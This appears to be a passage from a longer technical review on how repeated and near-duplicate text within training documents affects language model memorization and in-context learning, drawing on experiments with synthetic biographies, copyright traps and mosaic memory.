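Before anyone ran these tests on text, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) showed with images that clustering repeats changes how a model learns. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth character that the model had to label. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each. Since every character kept the same label throughout training, the model could either memorize the labels or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

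In clustered sequences, which the researchers call "bursty", the final character also appeared three times among the first eight. Another character appeared three times too, so the model could not succeed by choosing the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random. The researchers varied the share of clustered sequences. To test learning from context, they used two new characters in each sequence and randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1. To test learning in the weights, they used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

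More clustering improved learning from context and reduced learning in the weights. Using more characters, each of which then appeared less often, had the same effect, as did using more varied drawings of each character. Some models lost part of their ability to use context as training went on and relied more on their weights. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites later work that also found this fading, and other work in which repetition within the context made the ability to use context appear sooner.

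When character frequencies were skewed, one model learned both to use context and to store labels in its weights. In this experiment, a character's frequency was proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank from most to least common. With α = 1, close to the value for words in natural languages, the model could use context for new characters and recall the labels of the ten most common ones, but it never memorized the labels of the rare ones. If the same holds for text, a rare fact that appears only in clusters would be among the least likely to be stored in the weights.

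### Two mentions in synthetic biographies

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on text, because the researchers varied whether facts recur within a document. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study, and wrote five training paragraphs about each person, giving the same facts in different wording. They then trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch, with a 512-token window that could fit a short document.

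The researchers compared two training sets. In Single, a document mentions each person's facts only once. In Repeated, a document contains six paragraphs in random order, with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people. The model therefore has to find the university that belongs to the right person and can't just copy the last one it saw.

They tested the models with sentences for the model to complete, in wording that did not occur in training. They used four measures.

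| Measure | Person | Prompt | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | In the training set | No information | The fact from training |
| Context use | Not in the training set | A paragraph about the person and two about others | The fact in the prompt |
| Preference for weights | In the training set | A paragraph with altered facts | The fact from training |
| Preference for context | In the training set | A paragraph with altered facts | The altered fact |

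The two preferences need not add up to 100%, because the model can give an answer that matches neither.

Models trained on Single learned to recall facts but could not use the context. Models trained on Repeated learned to do both, and context use appeared first. Kim and colleagues suggest that context use came first because one copying mechanism works for every person, while recall requires learning each person's facts and how to retrieve them.

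The model still stored facts in its weights when documents repeated them. At the end of training on Repeated, it gave the correct completion a probability of 0.998 for people in the training set and 0.024 for people outside it, which is close to the 0.02 in the phone number example. But this does not show that the second paragraph helped. Training ran for 16,000 steps of 128 sequences, so if each sequence held one document, each person would have appeared in about 120 documents, and the first mentions alone may have been enough. The researchers compared which abilities appeared and did not measure how much a second mention added to recall.

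Recall also failed when they increased the number of people in Repeated to 100,000 or 200,000, though the model still learned to use context. They attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. But if training length stayed the same, each person also appeared in fewer documents. They report no run on Single with that many people, so it isn't clear whether the repeats contributed.

### When the context is sometimes wrong

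Models trained on Repeated consistently followed the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned, even for facts they could otherwise recall with near certainty. Most models trained on real text, by contrast, tend to keep to the learned answer when they assign it high probability.

In Repeated, copying always gives the right answer, so Kim and colleagues tried making it slightly unreliable. They changed each fact in the leading paragraph with a probability of 1% and left the later paragraph correct. The model still copied from the context early in training, but once it could recall the facts reliably, it relied increasingly on its weights instead. The researchers attribute this to a limit on copying, which can now be right at most 99% of the time, so recall becomes the better strategy once its accuracy passes that level.

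The size of the training push may explain why such a small amount of error matters. If the model copies so well that it gives a correct second mention a probability of 0.999, each consistent pair produces a push of only 0.001 at the second mention. When the first mention is wrong, copying gives the correct token almost no probability, and the push is close to 1. If 1% of first mentions are wrong, those pairs contribute about ten times as much total push as all the consistent pairs.

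As the model came to rely more on its weights, it lost much of its ability to use context, even for people absent from its training data. Its attention shifted from the relevant fact in the prompt towards the person's name. A skewed distribution of people, again with α = 1, prevented most of this loss. The table shows how accurately the model used context at the end of training.

| Altered facts | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
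|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With the skewed distribution, the model kept using context because rare people appeared too few times for it to store their facts. It relied more on its weights for the most common 5% of people and more on the context for the rarest 5%. Skew alone did not produce this split. For common people, a model trained with skewed frequencies and no altered facts gave the fact from training in 19.5% of conflicts and the altered one in 69.5%. With 1% of facts altered in training, the figures were 97.0% and 1.75%. When the skew was too strong (α = 2), most people appeared too rarely for recall to develop.

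To see whether real models develop in the same order, Kim and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia and Olmo on countries and their capitals. Both learned to use the context before they learned to recall capitals from their weights. Early in training, the models followed false capitals in the prompt, but as training continued they increasingly favored the capitals stored in their weights. By the end, this preference was stronger in larger Pythia models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, then reversed the preference.

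| Model | Real capital, before tuning | False capital, before | Real capital, after | False capital, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 86.8% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo 7B | 55.1% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 71.6% |

These checks show a similar sequence of events, but they cannot show that repeats inside documents caused it, because nobody varied the repeats in either model's training data. The researchers acknowledge this. They also say that using small models and synthetic biographies limits how far the results generalize, and that controlling these properties in real data would require training large models many times.

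### Whether the two experiments conflict

Chan and colleagues found that clustered repeats weakened learning in the weights, while Kim and colleagues found that models trained on documents with repeats still learned to recall facts. The results most likely differ because different predictions counted towards the loss. In Chan and colleagues' image task, only the prediction of the final character's label counted. In a clustered sequence, that character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model never had to predict a first mention. A higher share of clustered sequences therefore meant fewer predictions that required labels stored in the weights. In Kim and colleagues' biographies, as in ordinary language model training, every token counted, including first mentions that the model could not copy.

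Paraphrasing explains the difference less well. The second paragraph in Repeated used different wording, but the repeated characters in the image task were usually different drawings too. When the drawings varied more, the model relied more on context and less on its weights. Restating a fact in new words therefore does not guarantee that the model will store it in its weights, and in Park's experiment, paraphrases lost nearly all their value when they came after the original statement.

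Mixing several people in one document is also an unlikely explanation, because the image task had a competing character that appeared equally often. Both designs forced the model to match the right item before copying. *Contrast Matters* supports such designs because it found that contrast within a context separates useful learning from indiscriminate copying of labels. A document about one person lacks this contrast, so a model might copy its facts without matching them to that person.

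Although their headline results suggest less agreement, both experiments found that clean repeats encouraged the use of context and that a moderately skewed distribution allowed a model to use both context and weights. Neither measured how much a second mention adds to storage when the number of first mentions stays the same, which is the quantity that matters most here.

### Longer windows and stored knowledge

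If copying reduces the need to store information, longer windows should reduce it further, because they bring more earlier text into view. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, call this the Information Abundance Paradox, and the paper first appeared in August 2026 as *Information Abundance Paradox*. They begin with a short proof. Let I_k(ρ) be the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the average error at or below ρ, when the model can use a context of k tokens. For a longer context of m tokens,

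I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra tokens. The result shows that the weights could store less, but not that training will make them do so.

To test this, they trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on books of at least 65,536 tokens. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, with a window of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on multiple-choice questions, answered without supporting text, rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Loss on general text was lowest at about 8,192. For the two smallest model sizes, they also filled the windows with 512-token pieces of different books. Loss then hardly changed with window length, so both the gain and the decline seem to depend on connected text.

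A second experiment, by Uzunoglu and colleagues, controlled the context more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in four subjects, put eight documents before each question, and varied how many came from the question's subject. Models trained with eight relevant documents did better when the test included helpful documents, but worse when it didn't. When all the test documents were irrelevant, their accuracy was 3.7 to 7.5 percentage points lower than that of models trained with irrelevant documents. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer that the documents supported.

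The researchers also found that when the context was informative, a larger share of the training signal went to attention and a smaller share to the feed-forward layers. Fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers gave better results without context, while fine-tuning only attention made the models more dependent on context. This fits the idea that later mentions mainly train copying.

The evidence is less direct for repeated facts. A long stretch of a book repeats names and facts, but its style, plot and topic also help with prediction. The exam questions were not about the books. The best window was 512 tokens for a test set whose texts averaged 28 tokens and 8,192 for one whose texts averaged 504, so some of the decline may come from a mismatch between training and test lengths. In two of four artificial tasks, more examples in the context increased dependence on the context and also seemed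 to make the task easier to learn. They had little effect in the other two.

### What this predicts for one document

The number of windows that contain a fact should matter more for storing it in the weights than the number of mentions. The curves in the previous section mostly describe copies in separate documents. On those curves, ten mentions of Mara Voss's number in a short email thread should count as little more than one copy, while ten mentions spread through a book could count as nearly ten.

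The effect would then depend on the window length the developer chooses. If a book of 128,000 tokens has a mention every 12,800 tokens, windows of 2,048 tokens make every mention the first in its window, and the total push in the example is up to 9.8. With windows of 32,000 tokens, the book fills four windows, and the total is at most 4 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.05 = 4.22. If the whole book fits in one window, the total falls to 1.43. The real decline would probably be smaller, because copying becomes harder as the mentions get farther apart and more similar items appear between them.

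Repeated passes over the data also matter, because the model sees the first mention again in each epoch. This may help explain why GPT-2 could recite strings from a single web page. The copies of the string that occurred 311 times take up more than 12,000 characters, too many for one of GPT-2's 1,024-token windows, and the first copy in each window has no earlier copy in view. Over about 12 epochs, the model had to predict the string dozens of times without an earlier copy to draw on.

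Repeating a rule throughout one policy document should teach it to a model less effectively than stating it once in each of several documents. Similarly, a private number repeated within one document should be less of a risk than the count of copies suggests, provided the document fits in one context window. Consistent repeats may still change how the model uses the text in its context. In the biography experiment, they trained the model to favor a false statement in the prompt over a fact it had learned, but this does not mean the model would give the false statement without the prompt.

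Most of this is still a prediction, because the shadowing result comes from fine-tuning and the biography experiment did not isolate the effect of the second mention. Experiments that plant one passage many times in a single book test it more directly, as long as researchers record how many copies were in the same context window.

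## Experiments that plant one passage many times in a single book

The most direct test of repeats inside one document comes from research on copyright. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) wanted to help authors find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. Much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to expose copying, the researchers inserted a made-up passage, the trap, into a book up to 1,000 times. They then checked whether a model trained on the book showed any trace of it.

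### One trap in each book

The researchers put a different trap in each of 7,500 randomly chosen public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Most of the traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens of text generated by another language model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. They inserted each of these traps 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, at random places between words.

The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. Training included each book twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies in a book appeared 2,000 times.

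The researchers tried three membership tests on the traps. The most sensitive one divides CroissantLLM's loss on a passage by LLaMA-2 7B's loss on the same passage, which corrects for how hard the passage is to predict. The table shows this test's AUC for separating 500 traps from 500 similar passages that were not in the training data.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
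| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so any effect of repeating a 25- or 50-token trap 100 times was too small for this test to detect reliably. Meeus and colleagues suspected that training might treat the traps as noise because they were unrelated to the surrounding book. To check, they repeated real 50-token excerpts 100 times in the books they came from, but the AUC was still 0.492.

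The 100-token traps were easier to detect. Their AUC of 0.639 at 100 copies may be slightly inflated, since traps with a single copy already scored 0.550 and ten copies barely raised that. At 1,000 copies, the model had clearly retained something, but with an AUC of 0.748 the test would still give an author many wrong answers. The score for these traps rose steadily during training and was still rising at the end.

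These scores measure detection. The researchers did not test whether the model could recite a trap from its opening words, and recitation usually takes more copies.

### Surprising traps

Less predictable traps were easier to detect. The researchers sorted the traps by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One of the most predictable traps begins "A few days ago, I started a new exercise routine", and one of the least predictable begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year". For 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

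This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models need fewer copies to memorize strings that compress well. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They continued training Pythia models and inserted 256-token passages at regular intervals, with each copy in a separate training example. They also inserted versions of the passages with the tokens shuffled. In most cases the models recited longer stretches of the natural passages. But when a model did memorize a shuffled passage, its perplexity on that passage fell faster. The loss on a surprising passage has further to fall, which helps a membership test, but to recite the passage the model must get every token right.

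Meeus and colleagues also found that strings with more copies in the Pile tend to be more predictable. They conclude that such strings are easier to memorize, but their experiment suggests the opposite, at least for detection.

### How many copies share a window

CroissantLLM trained on windows of 2,048 tokens, and the average book had 98,000 tokens, or about 48 windows. Adding a thousand copies of a 100-token trap roughly doubles the book to 198,000 tokens, or about 97 windows with about ten copies each. Adding a hundred copies brings it to 108,000 tokens, or about 53 windows with about two copies each.

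The first copy in each window should matter most, because the model cannot copy it from earlier text. The number of first copies is the number of windows that contain the trap at all. If n copies fall at random into W windows, that number is about

W × (1 − e^(−n/W))

| Copies of a 100-token trap | Windows in the book | Copies per window | Windows with at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.02 | 1 |
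| 10 | 48 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 100 | 53 | 1.9 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 10.3 | 97 |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 therefore only about doubles the number of first copies. If later copies add almost nothing to memorization, 1,000 copies in one book would have about the same effect as 100 copies in separate documents. This could help explain why so many copies had so little effect, but it is a hypothesis, because Meeus and colleagues did not vary or record how many copies shared a window.

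Their scores give it only mixed support. The AUC for 100-token traps rose by 0.198 between 1 and 1,000 copies. If the rise had followed the number of first copies, the AUC at 100 copies would have been 0.641, and it was 0.639. For 50-token traps, the same calculation gives 0.58, but the actual AUC was 0.521, almost exactly what a rise in proportion to the total number of copies would give. Four noisy scores for each length are too few to show which count matters.

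### Other explanations for the weak result

Placement can explain at most part of the difference. Over two passes, CroissantLLM trained on about 190 windows containing any given 100-token trap that was planted 1,000 times. In the Hubble experiment, 64 copies in separate windows were enough for almost perfect detection with the 8-billion-weight model. Even if CroissantLLM learned nothing from the later copies in each window, its traps should have been easier to detect than they were, unless it also memorized less from each first copy than the Hubble model did.

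CroissantLLM probably did, since it has about a sixth as many weights as that Hubble model and trained on six times as much text. Meeus and colleagues also tried two existing methods for telling whether a book without traps was in the training data. Both methods did worse on CroissantLLM, scoring 0.513 and 0.524, than they had on other models, where they scored 0.86 and 0.88. Model size also mattered in the Pythia experiments, where the model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced longer stretches after 20 copies than the model with 160 million did after 40.

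The timing of the copies may have contributed too. CroissantLLM made one update for every 15.7 million tokens, or about 190,000 updates. According to Meeus and colleagues, shuffling the data spread the copies evenly through training. The model would then have trained on a window with a given 1,000-copy trap about once every 1,000 updates. When Huang, Yang and Potts inserted a passage once, the length the model could recite peaked 25 to 100 updates later and then declined. Much of what CroissantLLM learned from one window may therefore have faded before it trained on the next window with the same trap.

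CroissantLLM's training averaged each update over a batch of 7,680 windows, which could have further weakened the effect of each window. In the single-insertion test, larger batches did reduce recitation. But Xu and colleagues tested book excerpts that filled whole windows, and their model with 1 billion weights recited more of those with over 32 copies when they increased the batch from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens.

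The traps also had no fixed position or surroundings. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each planted excerpt with text that varied from copy to copy. They scored the overlap between the model's output and the true continuation, on a scale where unrelated passages get about 0.18. For excerpts with 128 copies, the 1-billion-weight model scored 0.744 with the original layout but 0.181 for the displaced text. The model had still learned something, because its perplexity on the displaced text fell from 41 at one copy to 16 at 128 copies. Variable placement should therefore make a trap hard to recite, but it is less likely to hide the trap from a test that measures loss, like the one Meeus and colleagues used.

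### The same number of copies, placed differently

A cleaner test would hold the number of copies fixed and vary only their placement. Research on human memory similarly compares massed repetition, where the repeats come together, with spaced repetition, where they are spread out.

The closest match in language model training comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models on web text and inserted examples of an invented task, comparing two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. Each example was at the start of its own training window. In one run, they added one example to every batch. In others, they added 10 every 10 batches, 20 every 20, and so on up to 100 every 100, which kept the total the same. Loss on the task was higher when the examples came in large clusters with long gaps, but short gaps made almost no difference.

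A simplified version of the experiment, with regression problems instead of text, suggests why. Small models learned some of the rare task from each cluster of examples, but updates from common tasks erased it before the next cluster. Larger models kept more and could build on it. This suggests that, for a small model like CroissantLLM, spreading copies evenly is better than clustering them, but that any long gap between copies hurts learning. However, the examples differed from one another, so the experiment measured how well the models learned a task and provides little evidence about how well they recite a passage.

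An older result points the other way. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) paused the training of a model with 125 million weights to train it on a batch of held-out text, then resumed training and tracked the share of the batch's tokens that the model still predicted correctly. Repeating the batch several times in a row raised the minimum of this share by about 0.01. Spacing the repeats out changed it by only about 0.001, whatever the gap. But they do not report using the same number of repeats in both conditions. Their measure may also understate the benefit of spacing, because the share can reach its minimum before the later repeats have had any effect.

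Spacing looks much more useful in *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026), which updated finished models with new text and mixed in older text to prevent forgetting. One method chose the older examples at random. The other used a schedule from flashcard software, which repeated an example after 1 update, then after 6, then at growing intervals as long as the model still predicted it well. Both methods nominally gave a fifth of each batch to older text.

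| Model | Accuracy on old facts, random choice | Accuracy on old facts, scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 25.2% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 51.6% |

Atreya and colleagues attribute the difference to scheduling. But the schedule also changes how many times each example appears, since well-remembered examples return less often. Some of TinyLlama's scores elsewhere in the study are as low as 11.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so trouble with the question format may explain part of the difference for that model. The questions also tested recall of facts, which can improve without any change in recitation.

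None of these three experiments put copies in the same window. The image-labelling task of Chan and colleagues did, and clustering the copies reduced learning in the weights. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the task's design controlled how often each item occurred overall, so clustering changed only where the repeats fell. Two later studies of small models differ on how much this matters. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that clustered sequences slowed learning in the weights early in training, but that final performance was the same at all levels of clustering. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), more copies per sequence tended to make the model skip the phase in which it memorized pairs in its weights.

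No experiment described here keeps the passage and the number of copies fixed and varies only whether the copies share a window. The trap experiments could be adapted to do this with little change. Researchers could take books of at least average length and insert 40 copies into each, placing one copy per window in some books and ten per window in others.

### A secret key in a log file

Suppose a server writes the same 25-token secret key on each of the 1,000 lines of a log file, and each line is 60 tokens long. The file fills about 30 windows of 2,048 tokens, with about 34 copies of the key in each. The model predicts only the first copy in each window without seeing an earlier one, so it does this for about 30 of the 1,000 copies. With windows of 32,000 tokens, it does this for only two.

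The most similar traps, which were 25 tokens long and had 1,000 copies each, reached an AUC of just 0.557. A model as small as CroissantLLM and trained on as much text would therefore probably retain little of the key. Because the key is random, it should also be harder to recite than ordinary prose, even if any trace of it is easier to detect.

Leaving the key in the training data would still be unwise. In a log file, every copy usually follows the same words, such as the name of the setting that holds the key. This gives the model a consistent cue that the traps lacked, and an attacker could use the same words as a prompt. The AUC also describes 500 traps together, so the model could have retained a few of them well. Larger models and more passes over the data increase the risk. GPT-2 recited random-looking strings that came from a single web page.

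If the number of windows matters more than the number of copies, 100 short log files with one copy each would be more dangerous than one long file with 1,000 copies.

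## Near-duplicates: when changed copies still add up

The lines of a real log file are rarely identical, because each has a new timestamp. Much other repeated text also varies slightly, as when a clinic copies a patient's record into every letter and changes the date, or a website reprints instructions with a few words altered. A program that looks for exact copies would treat each version as unique, but the model trains on all of them, and what it learns from their shared parts can add up.

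Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) call this effect mosaic memory in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. To see how it could work, suppose a model trains on a 100-token passage once and on nine altered versions, each with 10 randomly chosen tokens replaced. A given token survives in about eight of the nine versions, and the chance that all nine replace it is one in a billion. Together, the altered versions therefore raise the probability of every token in the original, although none contains the whole passage.

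An altered version should still help the model memorize the original less than an exact copy would. It trains the model to expect a different token at each replaced position. The replacements also change the context of the tokens that follow, so what the model learns about those tokens applies less well to the original.

### How much a changed copy counts

To measure the loss, Shilov and colleagues adapted the copyright trap experiment. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and chose about half by coin flips. They inserted each chosen passage, along with nine changed copies, at random places in a single book. They then trained existing models on 100 such books for one epoch and ran a membership test on the original passages.

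They also trained models on books with 1 to 10 exact copies of each passage. This let them look up how many exact copies would give the same AUC as the changed ones. If that number is ν and the total number of copies is n, the exact duplicate equivalent of one changed copy is

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both the numerator and the denominator because one copy is always the unchanged original. A changed copy with ρ = 1 counts as much as an exact one, and a copy with ρ = 0 adds nothing. In one run with 10 tokens replaced, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60.

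The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B. The replacement tokens were ones that another language model considered plausible in that position.

| Tokens replaced in each changed copy | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 as much as an exact copy, corresponds to replacing about five tokens. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results. Across the models, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 tokens replaced and from 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), gives the share retained after a 10% change as 60% to 80%. That wider range matches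 the paper's figures for several kinds of edit, including insertions.

AUC alone understates how much weaker changed copies are. When 10 tokens change, AUC falls only from 0.964 to 0.923, yet each changed copy adds about a third less to memorization than an exact copy. AUC is already close to its maximum at ten copies, so a few more or fewer barely change it. The same caution applies to an earlier, 2024 version of the study, which used different experiments and reported only AUC. The team fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten copies of a passage. Replacing 4 of the 100 tokens lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy.

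We can use ρ to convert a mixture of copies into a number of effective copies. Suppose a patient's record appears once in its original form and in ten letters that each change up to 10 of its 100 tokens. Shilov and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.7 for near-duplicates with this much editing, taken from real training data. The record then has about 1 + 10 × 0.7 = 8 effective copies, while a search for exact copies finds only one.

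In both versions of the study, all the copies were repeats within a document, but few shared a training window. The books in the 2026 experiments averaged 88,000 tokens, or about 43 windows of 2,048 tokens, so ten copies placed at random would fall in about nine different windows. The results should therefore carry over fairly well to near-duplicates in separate documents. They are weaker evidence about a page that restates a paragraph three times with small changes, where the model can copy the shared parts from the first version. Each change might briefly interrupt the copying and make the next few tokens harder to predict, but nobody has measured how much this adds to what the weights store.

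### Reciting a passage from changed copies

Shilov and colleagues tested recitation by giving the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and comparing the output with the real ending. They scored the match with BLEU, which runs from 0 for no shared wording to 1 for identical text.

| Copies in training | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exact | 0.175 | 0.308 |
| 1 exact, 9 with 10 tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
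| 1 exact | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The researchers conclude that near-duplicates affect recitation much as they affect detection. The changed copies clearly help, but they give only 41% to 45% of the improvement that nine more exact copies give. These percentages can't be compared directly with a ρ of 0.65, because there are no BLEU scores for between one and ten exact copies. The models also recited very little word for word. Even with ten exact copies, they completed only 4 or 5 of the 100 passages perfectly.

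### Joining the pieces

A model could learn the fragments of a passage without learning that they belong together. To separate these effects, Shilov and colleagues cut passages into 20-token pieces and scattered the pieces independently through the training data, where they would rarely share a window. These scattered copies had a ρ of 0.48. When the pieces stayed in order, ρ was 0.83 with one random token between neighbours and 0.70 with ten.

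The pieces were the same in every case, so the increase must come from the model learning how one piece leads to the next. The researchers suspect that attention learns to skip the inserted tokens, but they did not test this.

Order matters more than uninterrupted text. When shuffling reversed the relative order of just 10% of token pairs, ρ fell to about 0.53. But having the pieces near each other seems to help even when their order is wrong. When the researchers shuffled 10-token pieces so that half of all pairs were reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the same pieces scattered through the data.

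### Shared wording or shared meaning

Near-duplicates usually share both wording and meaning, and either could explain why they add up. The replacement tests suggest that wording matters more. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 if the new tokens fit the sentence and 0.54 if they were random. Replacing 15 tokens with ones that fit lowered ρ to 0.52, slightly below the result for 10 random tokens. The pattern was also much the same for passages that made no sense to begin with.

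Shilov and colleagues then used paraphrases as the changed copies, with three language models writing nine paraphrases of each passage. The table compares them with copies that had random replacements. Its last two columns show how much of the original wording the copies kept. The first gives the average number of the passage's 100 tokens that also appear in a copy, and the second gives the same average for the passage's 97 four-token runs.

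| Changed copies | ρ | Shared tokens | Shared four-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random replacements | 0.54 | 95 | 65 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 33 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 29 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 56 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 37 | 8 |

The closer a paraphrase stayed to the original wording, the more it helped the model memorize the passage. The researchers take this as evidence that paraphrases help mainly because of the words they share with the original.

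Overlap doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared fewer tokens and fewer four-token runs with the original than copies with 25 random replacements did, yet they had a higher ρ. The difference may be due to meaning, or to the random tokens, which disrupt the surrounding text more than a fluent paraphrase does. Overlap also varied widely among paraphrases, so a minority of very close ones may have raised the average. Shilov and colleagues accept that some memorization may depend on meaning.

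### Translations and larger models

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that semantic duplicates act increasingly like exact copies as models become more capable. This seems to conflict with the conclusion above.

They took 1,000 educational web pages and made several versions of each. Some were translations into Chinese, French or German. Others had about 5% of their words deleted or characters swapped, or had every other letter in capitals. For every version, the researchers calculated the gradient g, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on the text would make to the weights. They compared gradients by cosine similarity:

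sim(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

This is 1 if two texts would move the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions have nothing in common.

The similarity is related to memorization because a small training step on a translation x′ changes the loss on the original x by about −η g(x) · g(x′), where η is the step size. A step on the original changes it by about −η ‖g(x)‖². If the two gradients are about the same length, the ratio of these changes is about the cosine similarity, so a translation with a similarity of 0.3 would lower the loss on the original by about 0.3 times as much as an exact copy. This ratio is a rough counterpart of ρ, but it holds only for a single small step.

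In smaller models, several kinds of altered page were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English page. The gradients mostly reflected surface features, such as the language and the use of capitals. In more capable models, altered pages were consistently closer to the original than unrelated pages were. This difference grew during training and appeared earlier in larger models.

A translation can be more similar to the original than an unrelated page is and still be far from equivalent to an exact copy. If translations had similarities around 0.2 and unrelated pages around 0.1, a test might separate them perfectly, yet each translation would count as only a fifth of a copy. Kazdan and colleagues also didn't test whether training on a translation helps a model recite the original.

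Their main concern is wasted training data. They estimate how many independent documents a collection is worth as

n_eff = n / (1 + s(n − 1)/K)

where n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings, all equally common, and s measures how closely the gradients of texts with the same meaning align. Take ten versions of each of a million meanings. If a model treats every version as unrelated (s = 0), the collection is worth 10 million documents. At s = 0.1 it is worth about 5 million, and at s = 1 about 900,000. A more capable model would therefore get less new information from the same collection.

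The training runs behind this argument used exact repeats in place of semantic duplicates, because the researchers could not train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates. Their models had 34 million to 344 million weights. Drawing documents repeatedly from a small pool did little harm to the smallest models, but it raised the loss on new text by a larger percentage as model size increased. The runs show that exact repetition harms larger models more, but they did not test whether translations have the same effect.

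### Whether both findings can hold

A French translation can teach a model what an English passage asserts, but it cannot directly teach the order of the English words. Shilov and colleagues measured the loss on one exact 100-token sequence, and that loss depends heavily on wording. Kazdan and colleagues compared gradients for documents of up to 2,000 tokens, and names, facts and subject matter can all affect those gradients. A capable model could therefore learn the same facts from a page and its translation but still need copies with shared wording to recite either one.

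Model size may also explain part of the disagreement. Shilov and colleagues ran the paraphrase test only on GPT-Neo 1.3B. In the replacement tests, changed copies had slightly more relative weight in the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, than in the larger ones. The researchers took this as a sign that small models depend more on surface patterns, which would fit the gradient results. However, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B behaved alike, so there is no clear trend towards meaning within the range of sizes tested. The researchers say that larger models trained from scratch might balance surface patterns and meaning differently.

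The planting experiments are the better guide to whether a model will recite a passage, because they changed the training data and measured what the model retained. The gradient results are a reason not to assume that paraphrases will still have a low ρ in much larger models. Running the paraphrase test on a series of such models, with translations included, would show whether they do.

### Near-duplicates in a cleaned dataset

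Near-duplicates matter in practice only if training data contains many of them. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which made up almost half of the original data.

The researchers chose 100 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times, leaving out trivial ones such as long runs of spaces. They then looked for other versions of each passage by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. On average, each passage had about 3,000 further versions within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow one template and change only the name and a few details. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, a common further step, would still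 leave about 2,500 versions per passage within 20 edits.

At a ρ of 0.7, the 3,000 closest versions would add 2,100 effective copies to the 1,000 exact ones, for a total of about 3,100, roughly three times the exact count. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments that measured ρ used only nine changed copies of each passage, and each further copy might add less when there are thousands.

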